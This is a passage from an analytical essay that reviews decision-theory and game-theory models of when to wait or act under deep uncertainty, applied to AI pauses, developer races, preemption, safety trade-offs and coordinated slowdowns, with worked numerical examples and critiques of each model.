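*From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to DiGiovanni, offers a simple alternative, which is to compare the worst outcome of each choice and ask what could make it milder. It applies this to a pause in AI development. Without a pause, the worst case is that people deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices what is wrong with it. With a pause, reckless developers might build the same system anyway, and careful ones might release all their delayed work at once when the pause ended. The essay finds these outcomes equally bad, so the comparison also ends in a tie, though the essay argues that listing ways to soften each outcome makes the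 choice clearer.

That comparison ignores how likely expiry is. In the worked example, the worst outcome of acting is −80 and the worst outcome of waiting is F, so with F at −40 the rule recommends waiting even if the option is almost certain to expire. A milder version compares the average results under the least favorable probability. It still always favors waiting when F is 0, and when F is −40 it favors waiting if q is above 0.2, so it favors waiting in every incomparable case.

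Other critics would have the agent settle on a best guess. If that guess is one half, the thresholds return to 0.2 and 0.56, and a closing window can again justify action. One argument for settling on a best guess is that people have to choose something, which a deadline makes especially clear. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose is not a reason to choose one option over another. Another argument is that our intuitions are probably at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence about effects on this scale, and that we have to weigh it against biases that affect which considerations occur to us.

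Some people find that reply too demanding, since everyday decisions also rest on incomplete knowledge. Nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might be dangerous, but people still eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni sees the difference as one of degree. Any reasonable way of filling in the missing details leads to the same answer about the sandwich, while different reasonable ways lead to different answers about the far future. I think this is right about the far future, but many decisions about AI fall somewhere between the two cases.

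Magnus Vinding's prize-winning essay proposes a compromise in which preferences come in degrees. One of its formulas, as Aldred and Tremlett report, divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. With F at 0 and q at 0.5, waiting is worth 15 to 35 and acting −26 to 46, so waiting is preferable to a degree of about 0.33. With q at 0.1, acting is preferable, but only to a degree of 0.13. This seems a fair description of how a closing window should affect someone who is very unsure. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the edges of the ranges are themselves so vague that in practice nobody could say even to what degree one act was preferable.

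In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley keeps the set of probabilities but allows only acts that are best on at least one of them. For every act this excludes, some random mixture of other acts does better on all the probabilities. The rule could eliminate many half-measures, but it would not settle the choice between waiting and acting with F at 0, because each is best on some probabilities. Clifton also thinks that being best on one probability is weak support for an act. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be best on one probability and terrible on another, on which the employee ought to leave and campaign for a pause.

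DiGiovanni claims only that the total long-run consequences give no reason to prefer one act to another, inaction included. He does not conclude that nothing matters or that people should do nothing. People can still choose on the basis of honesty, compassion and obligations to particular people. A legislator facing a closing window might reasonably vote to protect people from a harm that is already happening, without claiming to know the law's effects over the next thousand years.

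### Agents that learn by acting

Waiting is much less attractive if the holder learns mainly by acting, rather than by waiting as assumed so far. *The Learning Trap* (2026), which the software engineer Dan Pandori submitted to the competition, simulates this idea. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, designed and programmed the simulation and wrote the essay. Pandori chose the line of criticism, read the code and reproduced the results.

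In the first model, each of three agents chooses 500 times between ten projects and a safe option worth 0. About half of the projects are harmful on average, and an agent gets a noisy report on a project only by trying it. One agent starts with precise probabilities, and the other two share the same wide set of probabilities. The "defaulter" tries a project only if the project's worst estimate is above 0, and otherwise takes the safe option. The "free-picker" chooses at random among the options that no other option clearly beats.

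Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the free-picker about 670, a difference that could be due to chance. The defaulter earned 0 because it never tried a project. All its estimates began too wide to rule out harm, and it could narrow them only by trying one. The free-picker began with eleven live options and ended with one. So the loss came from choosing the safe option whenever the agent could not compare its options, not from the imprecise probabilities themselves.

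The essay concedes that none of this applies without feedback. In its second model, an agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite effects and never observes the result. Over 200,000 trials, an agent acting on its best guess did no better than one tossing a coin.

The third model adds time. The agent can stay with a familiar activity worth 1 per step or try an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar activity succeeds, it is worth 2 per step from then on. If it fails, the agent loses 50 once and returns to the familiar one. Trying it is better when the chance of success exceeds 51/(T + 51), where T is the number of steps available. This threshold is 84% with 10 steps, 34% with 100 and 9% with 500. With 500 steps, an agent who thinks the chance could be anywhere from 15% to 90% therefore has a clear reason to explore, even under the strict rule.

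*The Learning Trap* is a good answer to anyone who treats inaction as the safe choice under uncertainty. It is less useful against DiGiovanni, who pointed out in the comments that he had never recommended inaction. He also replied that the agent does not know T. If T could be anywhere from 100 to 500, an agent who allows for a 15% chance of success can no longer say that exploring is better, because at that chance exploring needs about 290 steps to be the better choice.

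In the third model, a closing window weakens the case for acting, because exploration is less valuable when the agent has less time to use what it learns. This is awkward for people who appeal to urgency because they expect the decisive events in AI within a few years.

Another problem with the first model is that the agent soon receives a report on the thing it cares about, whereas nobody will report back on how an AI policy affected the next ten thousand years. The third model assumes only that contact with a new field reveals what matters in it. DiGiovanni objects that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones that could reverse the verdict. Pandori replies that this is an empirical disagreement about whether skill at short- and medium-term prediction carries over to the long term.

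The simulation fits near-term questions better. A company that gives a new model to a few hundred users will soon learn how they misuse it, and a regulator can learn from a reporting rule whether companies comply. But these are small, reversible steps. In the simulation, the agent survives every mistake and can choose again. The simulation's defaulter also cannot do research while it waits. Someone who tests systems in a laboratory while waiting is learning too, so the simulation is not evidence against waiting in that way.

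### Searching too long and stopping too early

Even when research produces evidence, people who guard against the worst case may judge badly when to stop. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) analyzes someone who must eventually take one of two irreversible actions and can pay to keep looking for evidence first. One example is the head of a biotech company trying to show that a drug works. A breakthrough would prove that it does. The longer none comes, the less promising the drug looks, but the lack of success could also be bad luck.

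A person with a single probability searches until the chance that the drug works falls low enough, then gives up. The person in the model has a range of probabilities and judges each plan by the one that makes it look worst. Early on, the worst case is wasting the search on a drug that does not work, but near the planned stopping point it becomes abandoning a drug that does. So the person keeps searching well past that point.

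Auster and colleagues find that when uncertainty is modest, the typical mistake is to search too long. When it is large, people who foresee being drawn into an endless search may overcorrect by stopping early, at a randomly chosen time. An observer would see either prolonged indecision or a sudden, poorly supported decision, and greater uncertainty makes the stopping time less predictable.

The person in this model can always rank the choices, so the model does not describe someone who finds them incomparable. It may still describe many cautious institutions fairly well. An agency that won't approve an AI system until it can rule out the worst case may find there is always one more test to run. In the model, options never expire, and the only penalty for a long search is its running cost. If a rival could end the option during the search, the extra months of testing would also reduce the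 agency's chance of using the results.

Both mistakes arise because the person cannot commit their later self to a plan. In the model, someone who could commit at the outset would not need to stop early as a precaution, and would not keep searching past the point where they had meant to stop. A decision date that the agency cannot easily postpone could help prevent both mistakes, provided the agency also decides in advance what to do if the evidence is still unclear.

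## Models in which a rival may move first

In the worked example, the option expired at a constant rate. A rival instead chooses when to move, partly based on what it expects the holder to do, so each side may hurry mainly because it expects the other to.

### How undercutting shortens the wait

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms that each choose when to adopt a new technology. To illustrate pre-emption, suppose that moving first at time t is worth 2t until t reaches 5 and stays at 10 after that, while moving second is always worth 4. A firm without a rival waits until time 5 and gets 10.

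Now suppose there are two firms, and one plans to move at time 5. The other would get 4 by moving second, but 9.8 by moving first at 4.9. The first firm can foresee this and would rather move at 4.8. The same reasoning rules out any planned date later than 2, because moving slightly earlier is better than moving second. At 2, moving first is worth 4, the same as moving second, so neither firm has a reason to move earlier. One firm moves at 2, the other follows, and each gets 4.

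Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization. With two firms, the threat of pre-emption erodes the first mover's advantage until moving first and moving second are equally good, although this does not hold in general for three or more firms. The two firms in the example collect 8 between them. They would have collected 14 if one had waited until time 5 and the other had moved second. The first move comes early because neither firm can count on the other to wait, not because either is impatient or misinformed. If the value of moving first grows because the firms are learning, they also stop learning at time 2 instead of time 5.

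The result depends on how much worse it is to come second. If second place were worth 8, the first firm would move at time 4. If it were worth nothing, the first firm would move immediately and also get nothing. The result also depends on how soon the rival can be ready. If one firm cannot move before time 4, the other can wait until just before then and get almost 8.

### When both firms hold back

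*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that can each pay a fixed cost to start looking for the same discovery. The first to find it gets a patent and the other gets nothing. The patent's value moves up and down at random, which gives the firms a reason to wait. Once a firm has started, it has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, so a firm that starts after its rival can still win.

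A firm that starts first searches alone for a time. But the rival then has less reason to wait, because it could lose the patent at any moment, so it starts sooner. If the time spent searching alone is valuable enough, one firm pre-empts the other. Otherwise, both may delay, and each "holds back from investing in the fear of starting a patent race."

Weeds's formulas show how large both effects can be. Suppose a project costs $1 million, the interest rate is 5%, and the patent's value fluctuates by 20% a year with no trend. An active firm has a 20% yearly hazard rate of discovery. The project breaks even when the patent is worth $1.25 million, but a lone firm should wait until it is worth about $2.33 million. With two firms, one starts at $1.31 million, just above break-even. At that moment each firm's position is worth about $11,500, while a lone firm's option would be worth about $250,000,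 so competition reduces the option's value by over 90%.

If the patent's value instead fluctuates by 60% a year and the hazard rate is only 5%, a lone firm should wait until the patent is worth about $10.8 million. Two rivals can both wait until it is worth $16.2 million. They wait longer because each knows that if it starts, the other will start too and may make the discovery first.

Competition reduces the value of waiting most when the first firm to start will probably finish before its rival can respond. It reduces that value less when success comes slowly and the prize is very uncertain. Weeds compares firms that wait to long-distance runners who stay together until one breaks away near the end. When the wait ends, both firms start at once, so a long wait is no evidence that the final stage will be calm.

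The restraint is also fragile, because even in the second case each firm has good reason to start early if it expects the other to. Weeds regards joint delay as the more likely outcome because both firms prefer it, and calls the alternative somewhat irrational. This reasoning is more convincing for two companies that know each other's business than for two states that suspect each other's motives. The firms in this model also cannot stop once they have started, unlike those in models where rivals slow down in response to each other.

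### Trading safety for speed

An AI developer can get ahead by taking fewer precautions as well as by starting sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

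Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful team is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

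s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The table gives the chance of disaster for other cases, with µ = 1 throughout.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
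| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams increases it in most cases. Risk falls as µ rises, because the winner then depends mostly on skill and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. Above that level, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.4. Teams that discover they are close together therefore take large risks, while teams that know nothing about capabilities keep some precautions in case they would have won anyway.

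The model has no dates, and nobody in it can wait or learn. It shows how competition can reduce precautions, but a team's only choice is how much safety to give up. The percentages are too artificial to use as forecasts because they depend on an arbitrary scale on which one unit of safety trades for exactly one unit of capability.

### When waiting makes the technology safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) added learning in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Two states develop a risky military technology, and each has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period each state has the same chance of rising a level, and may deploy or wait. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or a less capable one that it understands better and is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third level it can deploy without risk.

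A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1. Delay itself does not lower payoffs, so the only reason to deploy early is to avoid losing the race, and a state with no rival would wait for the third level.

Consider two states tied at the second level. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning safely, so each expects to lose e/2. A state that deploys the cautious version now has some chance of settling the race, and if it does, it no longer faces that expected loss. But it also accepts a risk of disaster. Under the model's main conditions, both states can keep waiting if

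(chance of settling the race) × e/2 ≤ risk of disaster.

Suppose the cautious version settles the race half the time and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. The states wait only if that version carries a disaster risk of at least 7.5%, so they deploy a moderately dangerous technology even though they would hold back a very dangerous one. If the risk is 5%, they deploy, although waiting would have removed the risk completely, and one in ten of the races settled in this way would end in disaster.

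For this reason, safety research can do harm. In one example with low enmity, each use of the most capable version that a state can build carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys while one is behind, and both deploy the cautious version if they become tied. If researchers reduce the risk to just under 17%, both states deploy their most capable version at every stage, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Further safety improvements then make disaster less likely again. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have larger ones to share.

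What a trailing state does also depends on how much it minds losing. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it waits and deploys only if it catches up. If enmity is high and its technology might work, it risks deploying while still behind. In another of the paper's examples, the same capability carries an 11% risk of disaster for a state at the limit of its knowledge, but only 1% once the state has caught up. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, although Stafford and colleagues warn outsiders against trying to manipulate the gap between rivals and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

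These results are something of a best case, because when the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest risk. In some cases each state would hold back only if it expected the other to do so, and nothing in the model ensures that it will have this expectation.

### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Tan (2026) presents a more pessimistic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that the size of a catastrophe may not deter rivals at all. Two players can deploy AGI, and the first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first player gets its whole value, V, while the second gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each player loses D.

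Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, V is 50 and D is 200. The first to deploy expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −10. The other expects −40. If nobody deploys, both get 0.

Going first is better than coming second when πV is greater than I, which here means V is above 12.5. D does not affect this condition, because both players bear the expected loss of 40 whoever goes first. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region." If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players race at an expected loss.

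Waiting would benefit the pair, because in Tan's model π rises with time spent on safety research. If both waited until π reached 0.95, the first to deploy would expect 27.5 and the other −10, for a combined 17.5 instead of −50.

The condition for racing compares going first with coming second, and leaves out the case in which nobody deploys. A player who is confident that the rival will hold back gets 0 by waiting and −10 by deploying, so should wait. Let w be the probability that the rival will hold back as long as the player does. Waiting is worth −40(1 − w), which is better than deploying if w is above 75%. If D is 400, deploying is worth −50 and waiting is worth −80(1 − w), so waiting is better if w is above only 37.5%.

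If there is some chance that the rival will hold back, a larger catastrophe makes waiting easier to justify. Tan's result that the size of the catastrophe (D) is irrelevant therefore holds only when that chance (w) is zero. The same is true of Tan's prediction that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race. If each side thought the other might stop, an accident that convinced both that D was larger could slow the race.

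Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way and each side should take the other's acceleration as given. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modelled the choice before a race begins and found that restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan also points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. That fits the model, but leaders might also have sped up because they thought a catastrophe unlikely or the benefits very large.

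Undercutting is a better reason to expect a rival to deploy at a loss. With V at 50, deployment breaks even once π reaches 0.84. If both players expect safety research to raise π that far, each knows that the other will soon want to deploy and would rather deploy slightly before the other does, so the deployment date moves earlier, as in the first example. If they expect deployment to remain a loss, neither has a reason to undercut the other.

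Whether there is a race therefore depends on how the players expect V and π to change. Tan assumes that V grows at random, but says that this process does not determine the thresholds, which come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. Tan does not calculate the best date to deploy or the value of the option to wait, and leaves both to future research. The paper explains well why someone who expects to lose a race would go first, but it does not explain how the rivals came to expect the worst of each other.

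### Different safety standards and unknown risks

The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision only if both players are equally safe. Suppose a player believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Going first then reduces the chance of a loss of 200 by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20, twice the cost of deploying. The player would rather deploy a system with no commercial value than let the rival go first. Tan calls this additional motive the saviour premium. Both players may have it, because each may believe it is the safer one, although at most one can be right. The premium grows with the size of the loss, D, so the players most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

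The player in Tan's model knows π, but uncertainty about it mostly cancels out if the rival is certain to deploy an equally risky system, as it did with the less careful rival in the worked example. If π could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 and V is 50, going first is still better than coming second by 25 to 35. Uncertainty about the catastrophe therefore slows a race only if the players think it possible that nobody will deploy.

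### If coming second is worth something

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, because the first AGI would give its owner decisive military and economic superiority. This assumption is about a future system and does not describe the AI models companies have released so far.

The model can allow for this by giving the second player a share S of the value if the system is safe. The threshold for going first becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). The table shows the effect for I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 200.

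| Second player's share | Going first beats coming second if V is above | Deploying first is worth more than nothing if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 78.1 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 104.2 |
| 44.4% | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Giving the loser a modest share of the prize delays the race but does not prevent it. Here the range in which players race at a loss disappears only when the second player gets about 44% of the prize, and this threshold approaches one half as D grows. If the second player gets a fifth, the result is less extreme, but players still race at a loss over some range.

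Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits of AGI. But the loser must believe that the winner will pay. A company can enforce such a contract in court, but a state that expects its rival to dominate it cannot. Tan also proposes making developers deposit money that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification. Only the first to deploy risks the deposit, so it does not cancel out. The deposit would have to be 2D to remove the problem entirely. Tan accepts that this is impossible when D is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

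Tan also finds that monitoring could help early in a race but do harm near the end. Early on, a leader that can verify its rival is far from ready has no need to hurry. Near the end, a player that sees its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. Armstrong and colleagues similarly find that teams take the greatest risks when they know they are close in capability.

### Laboratory tests

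All these models assume that players can calculate their best move, which is hard for people facing a random process and an unknown rival. *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) reports an experiment in which people played without a rival. They watched the value of an investment rise and fall and decided when to pay a fixed cost to take it, knowing that the opportunity could vanish at any time. They invested close to the best point when the best choice was to wait for only a small profit. When waiting for a larger profit was best, they invested too early at first but came close to the best point by the last 20 of 80 rounds.

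Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, then added rivals in an experiment with 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student played ten rounds alone, 25 rounds in groups of three and then ten more alone. The computer formed new groups for each of the 25 group rounds, for a total of 600 contests. In each contest the first to invest received the current value minus a private cost between 50 and 80 points, and the others got nothing.

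The value moved up or down by 3% five times a second. The opportunity expired after about 29 seconds on average for half the students and about 67 seconds for the other half. According to the theory, a lone investor with a cost of 60 should wait until the value reaches about 90 in the first condition and 108 in the second. With two rivals, that investor should invest at roughly 66 in either condition.

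When they had rivals, the students behaved much as the theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the median investment came at a value of about 66 or 67 in both conditions. When students played alone, the median was about 80 in the first condition and 87 in the second, so many of them invested too early even without a rival. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the contests. Students also accepted smaller profits as the competitive rounds went on, so experience made them hurry more. In the published version, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) conclude that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which people invest.

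This is good evidence that ordinary people respond strongly to the threat of pre-emption within minutes, even without training in game theory. Many seem to have aimed for roughly the same profit whatever their cost. A student who did this well would have earned within a cent per round of the theoretical best, without needing to calculate the best strategy.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about AI developers. The students earned $19.56 on average, and nobody else suffered if they invested too soon. The software did not let them invest below their own cost, so they could not lose money, and the experiment could not test Tan's central claim that people will go first at an expected loss to avoid coming second. The students also knew the odds and acted for themselves, while a company has a board, investors and staff who may disagree about the risk and the prize.

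Waiting also didn't teach the students whether the investment was a good one, since its value was always on the screen. *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2019) tested waiting to learn, but without rivals. Participants chose between options of uncertain value, either immediately or after gathering more information. They gathered too much when information was expensive and too little when it was cheap, and so lost between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned. People may therefore misjudge how long to keep learning even without a rival.

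The competing students also had little chance to build trust, because they met new opponents every round and learned what the others had done only after the round ended. The few leading AI developers, by contrast, face the same rivals year after year and can usually see what they release. Anderson and colleagues did not test pairs of investors, but thought pairs might try to collude, as they have in many other laboratory experiments.

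## Models in which rivals can wait together

Tan's players race because each assumes the other will. If each thinks the other might stop, a shared danger can give them a reason to stop together. The two sides hold the option to wait jointly, because either can end the wait by pressing ahead.

### When holding back becomes the best reply

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, gives a simple version of the argument. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, both get 0. If either or both build, a catastrophe occurs with probability p, and each side loses D. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains W.

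If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD. When p is low, this is positive and each side should build regardless of what the other does, although both might prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma people usually mean by an AI race. Once p exceeds W/(W + D), each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Each still prefers to build if the other builds, because it then faces the danger anyway and building gives it a chance to win.

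Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, both sides holding back or both building, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the situation becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. Above that level, neither side wants to break an agreement it expects the other to keep, so the main difficulty is verification and assurance. One commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning almost as much as survival. If W equals D, the situation becomes a stag hunt only at a 50% risk.

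Even a very high risk of disaster may not end a race that has already begun. In a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careful players get 59 points each. If no disaster occurs, two reckless players get 68 each, and a reckless player facing a careful one gets about 122. A careful player facing a reckless one gets only 5.4. Mutual care is an equilibrium when the risk is above about 52%, but mutual recklessness is also an equilibrium until the risk reaches 92%. At a risk of 80%, two reckless players expect 13.6 points each. They would both do better if both were careful, but a player who switched to care alone would get only 5.4.

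### How far rivals go before they stop

In these games each side chooses once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two firms will push a dangerous technology if they can watch each other and stop at any time. They were partly responding to the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too.

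In the model, both firms improve their technology at the same speed until each stops, after which it cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Only the more advanced technology creates a risk of disaster, and only while it is still advancing, as if crossing some unknown level of technology would trigger it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

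A firm should take another step as long as the proportional increase in profit from that step exceeds the chance that it causes a disaster. The interest rate does not affect this decision, because the step either raises or destroys the whole stream of future profit.

For example, suppose that a firm's profit equals the square root of its own technology times its share of the two firms' total technology, and that the disaster rate is 0.05 per unit of progress. If the firm is at x and its rival at y, its profit grows at the rate

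1.5/x − 1/(x + y).

A monopolist has no rival, so y is 0 and the rate is 0.5/x. The monopolist stops when x reaches 10, where the rate falls to 0.05. For two tied firms the rate is 1/x, which falls to 0.05 only when both reach 20. They have more reason to continue because each step also gains market share.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two values bound how far rivals advance. The leading firm always gets at least as far as a monopolist would, because a rival's progress only gives it more reason to advance. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond 20. At that point a firm gains nothing by continuing once its rival has stopped, so either firm can stop and expect the other to notice and stop too.

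Both firms would do better to stop together at 10, because their market shares stay the same when they advance together. But if one stopped at 10, the other would continue alone to about 17 and take almost two thirds of the market. If the firms hardly discount the future, each would rather let the other stop first, and both continue to 20. Compared with stopping together at 10, this raises the chance of a disaster on the way from 39% to 63% and lowers each firm's expected long-run profit by about 14%. Being able to watch each other limits the race, but the firms still stop much later than they would like.

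The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If a powerful system stays dangerous for as long as it exists, stopping only prevents the risk from growing. In the example, where the disaster rate is constant, neither firm would then ever have a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh add that firms already facing a high background risk have less to protect, so they may race for longer.

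### Slow news and low trust

A firm may not learn for months that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study this with an example in which a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% per unit of time and its rival's progress lowers it by 25%. The disaster rate is 1 while either firm is racing, and the interest rate is 10%. If the unit of time is a year, a race would cause a disaster after one year on average.

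If both firms stop now, each has a future worth 10 times its current yearly profit. If both race forever, that falls to 1.2 times, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.7 times. Stopping first is worth 4.7 times yearly profit if the rival takes a year on average to notice, and 9.1 times if it takes a month. Racing forever is therefore an equilibrium only if a rival would take more than 15 years on average to notice that the other firm had stopped.

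When firms detect a rival's stop faster than that, each still wants the other to stop first. Continuing to race after a rival has stopped, until the stop becomes visible, is worth 6.9 with a one-year delay and 9.6 with a one-month delay. Both firms may therefore keep racing for a while past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information. When detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

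Doubts about the rival are a bigger obstacle to waiting together. Suppose each firm might be a type that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh call "crazy." A reasonable firm can then try to end the race either by stopping at an agreed time, trusting its rival to do the same, or by stopping first and hoping its rival notices and follows. For each approach, the table gives the lowest probability of a reasonable rival that makes it worthwhile, calculated from their formulas.

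| Average time to notice a stop | Both stop at an agreed moment | One firm stops first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5.2% |

With a delay of two or four years, two thresholds divide trust into three zones. Below the lower threshold, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between the two, an agreed stop can hold, but an endless race is also possible. Above the higher threshold, stopping first is worthwhile, so two reasonable firms are less likely to race forever. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is reasonable and news takes three months to arrive, the probability that two reasonable firms never stop is below 0.5%. The middle zone disappears when the delay is shorter than about 13 months.

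Better monitoring can first prevent early stopping and then make it possible again. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is reasonable. If it takes four years to see that a rival has stopped, an agreed stop can hold. Once that delay falls below about 2.3 years, each firm does better to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, because it loses little by checking first. If both do this, neither stops. Once the delay falls below about seven months, a reasonable rival would follow so soon that stopping first is worth the risk.

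The required probabilities are low here because racing is much worse than stopping together. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm facing a one-year delay would need about a 25% chance that its rival was reasonable before it stopped first, up from 11%.

### Adjusting speed instead of stopping

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading system is above this threshold, so a firm that pauses there still faces risk until the threshold catches up. The firms avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

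Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. If the disaster rate above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes:

(1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a.

Suppose that a is 40% a year, b is 20% and g is one half. The cutoffs are then disaster rates of 10% and 20% a year. Below 10%, the firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the safety. Between 10% and 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, although both firms prefer pacing. Above 20%, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a firm with a lead would slow down for a time even if its rival never did.

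These cutoffs include only the firms' lost profits, so a 9% yearly chance of disaster would not be enough to make the firms slow down, however much the disaster would harm everyone else.

Faster safety research makes cooperation easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If safety advances at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 5% and 10%, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. Stafford and colleagues found that small safety improvements could make a race more dangerous by tempting states to deploy riskier versions. Faster safety progress also makes racing somewhat safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but this effect is smaller than that of giving up less growth.

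Between the two cutoffs, one firm cannot bring about joint pacing just by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival always races ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. But the firms can sustain joint pacing if each keeps to the safe pace until either departs from it, then races forever. The threat to race is credible because racing is also an equilibrium.

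But the option to pace together can expire. If the leading systems are already above the threshold, the firms have to pause and bear the risk until safety catches up. Suppose the disaster rate in the example is 15% and the firms discount the future at 30% a year. Under the pacing strategies in the paper, two tied firms pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. If it would take longer, both keep racing indefinitely. This is a problem for plans to hurry now and pause later, such as Bostrom's, because a long enough sprint could leave the firms unwilling to pause.

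### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use their newest systems internally before releasing them. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival can respond. A longer delay makes this lead larger and the threat of retaliation weaker.

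In the same example, with a disaster rate of 11%, pacing survives only if the delay is at most about six months. The limit is 13 months at 12% and three years at 15%. At 20% or more, pacing survives any delay, because the danger alone is enough reason not to race. Visibility therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the delay by giving outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuous access to their internal work. In earlier models, teams took greater risks once they knew how close their rivals were, but those teams learned about each other's capabilities before a single contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm also learns whether its rival is keeping to the agreed speed, and can respond. An evaluator might be able to confirm that a company is keeping to that speed without revealing exactly what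 its systems can do.

### When states would choose a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say it would be against each country's interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of two states that each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe does harm C to each state. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses creates no risk but is less likely to win.

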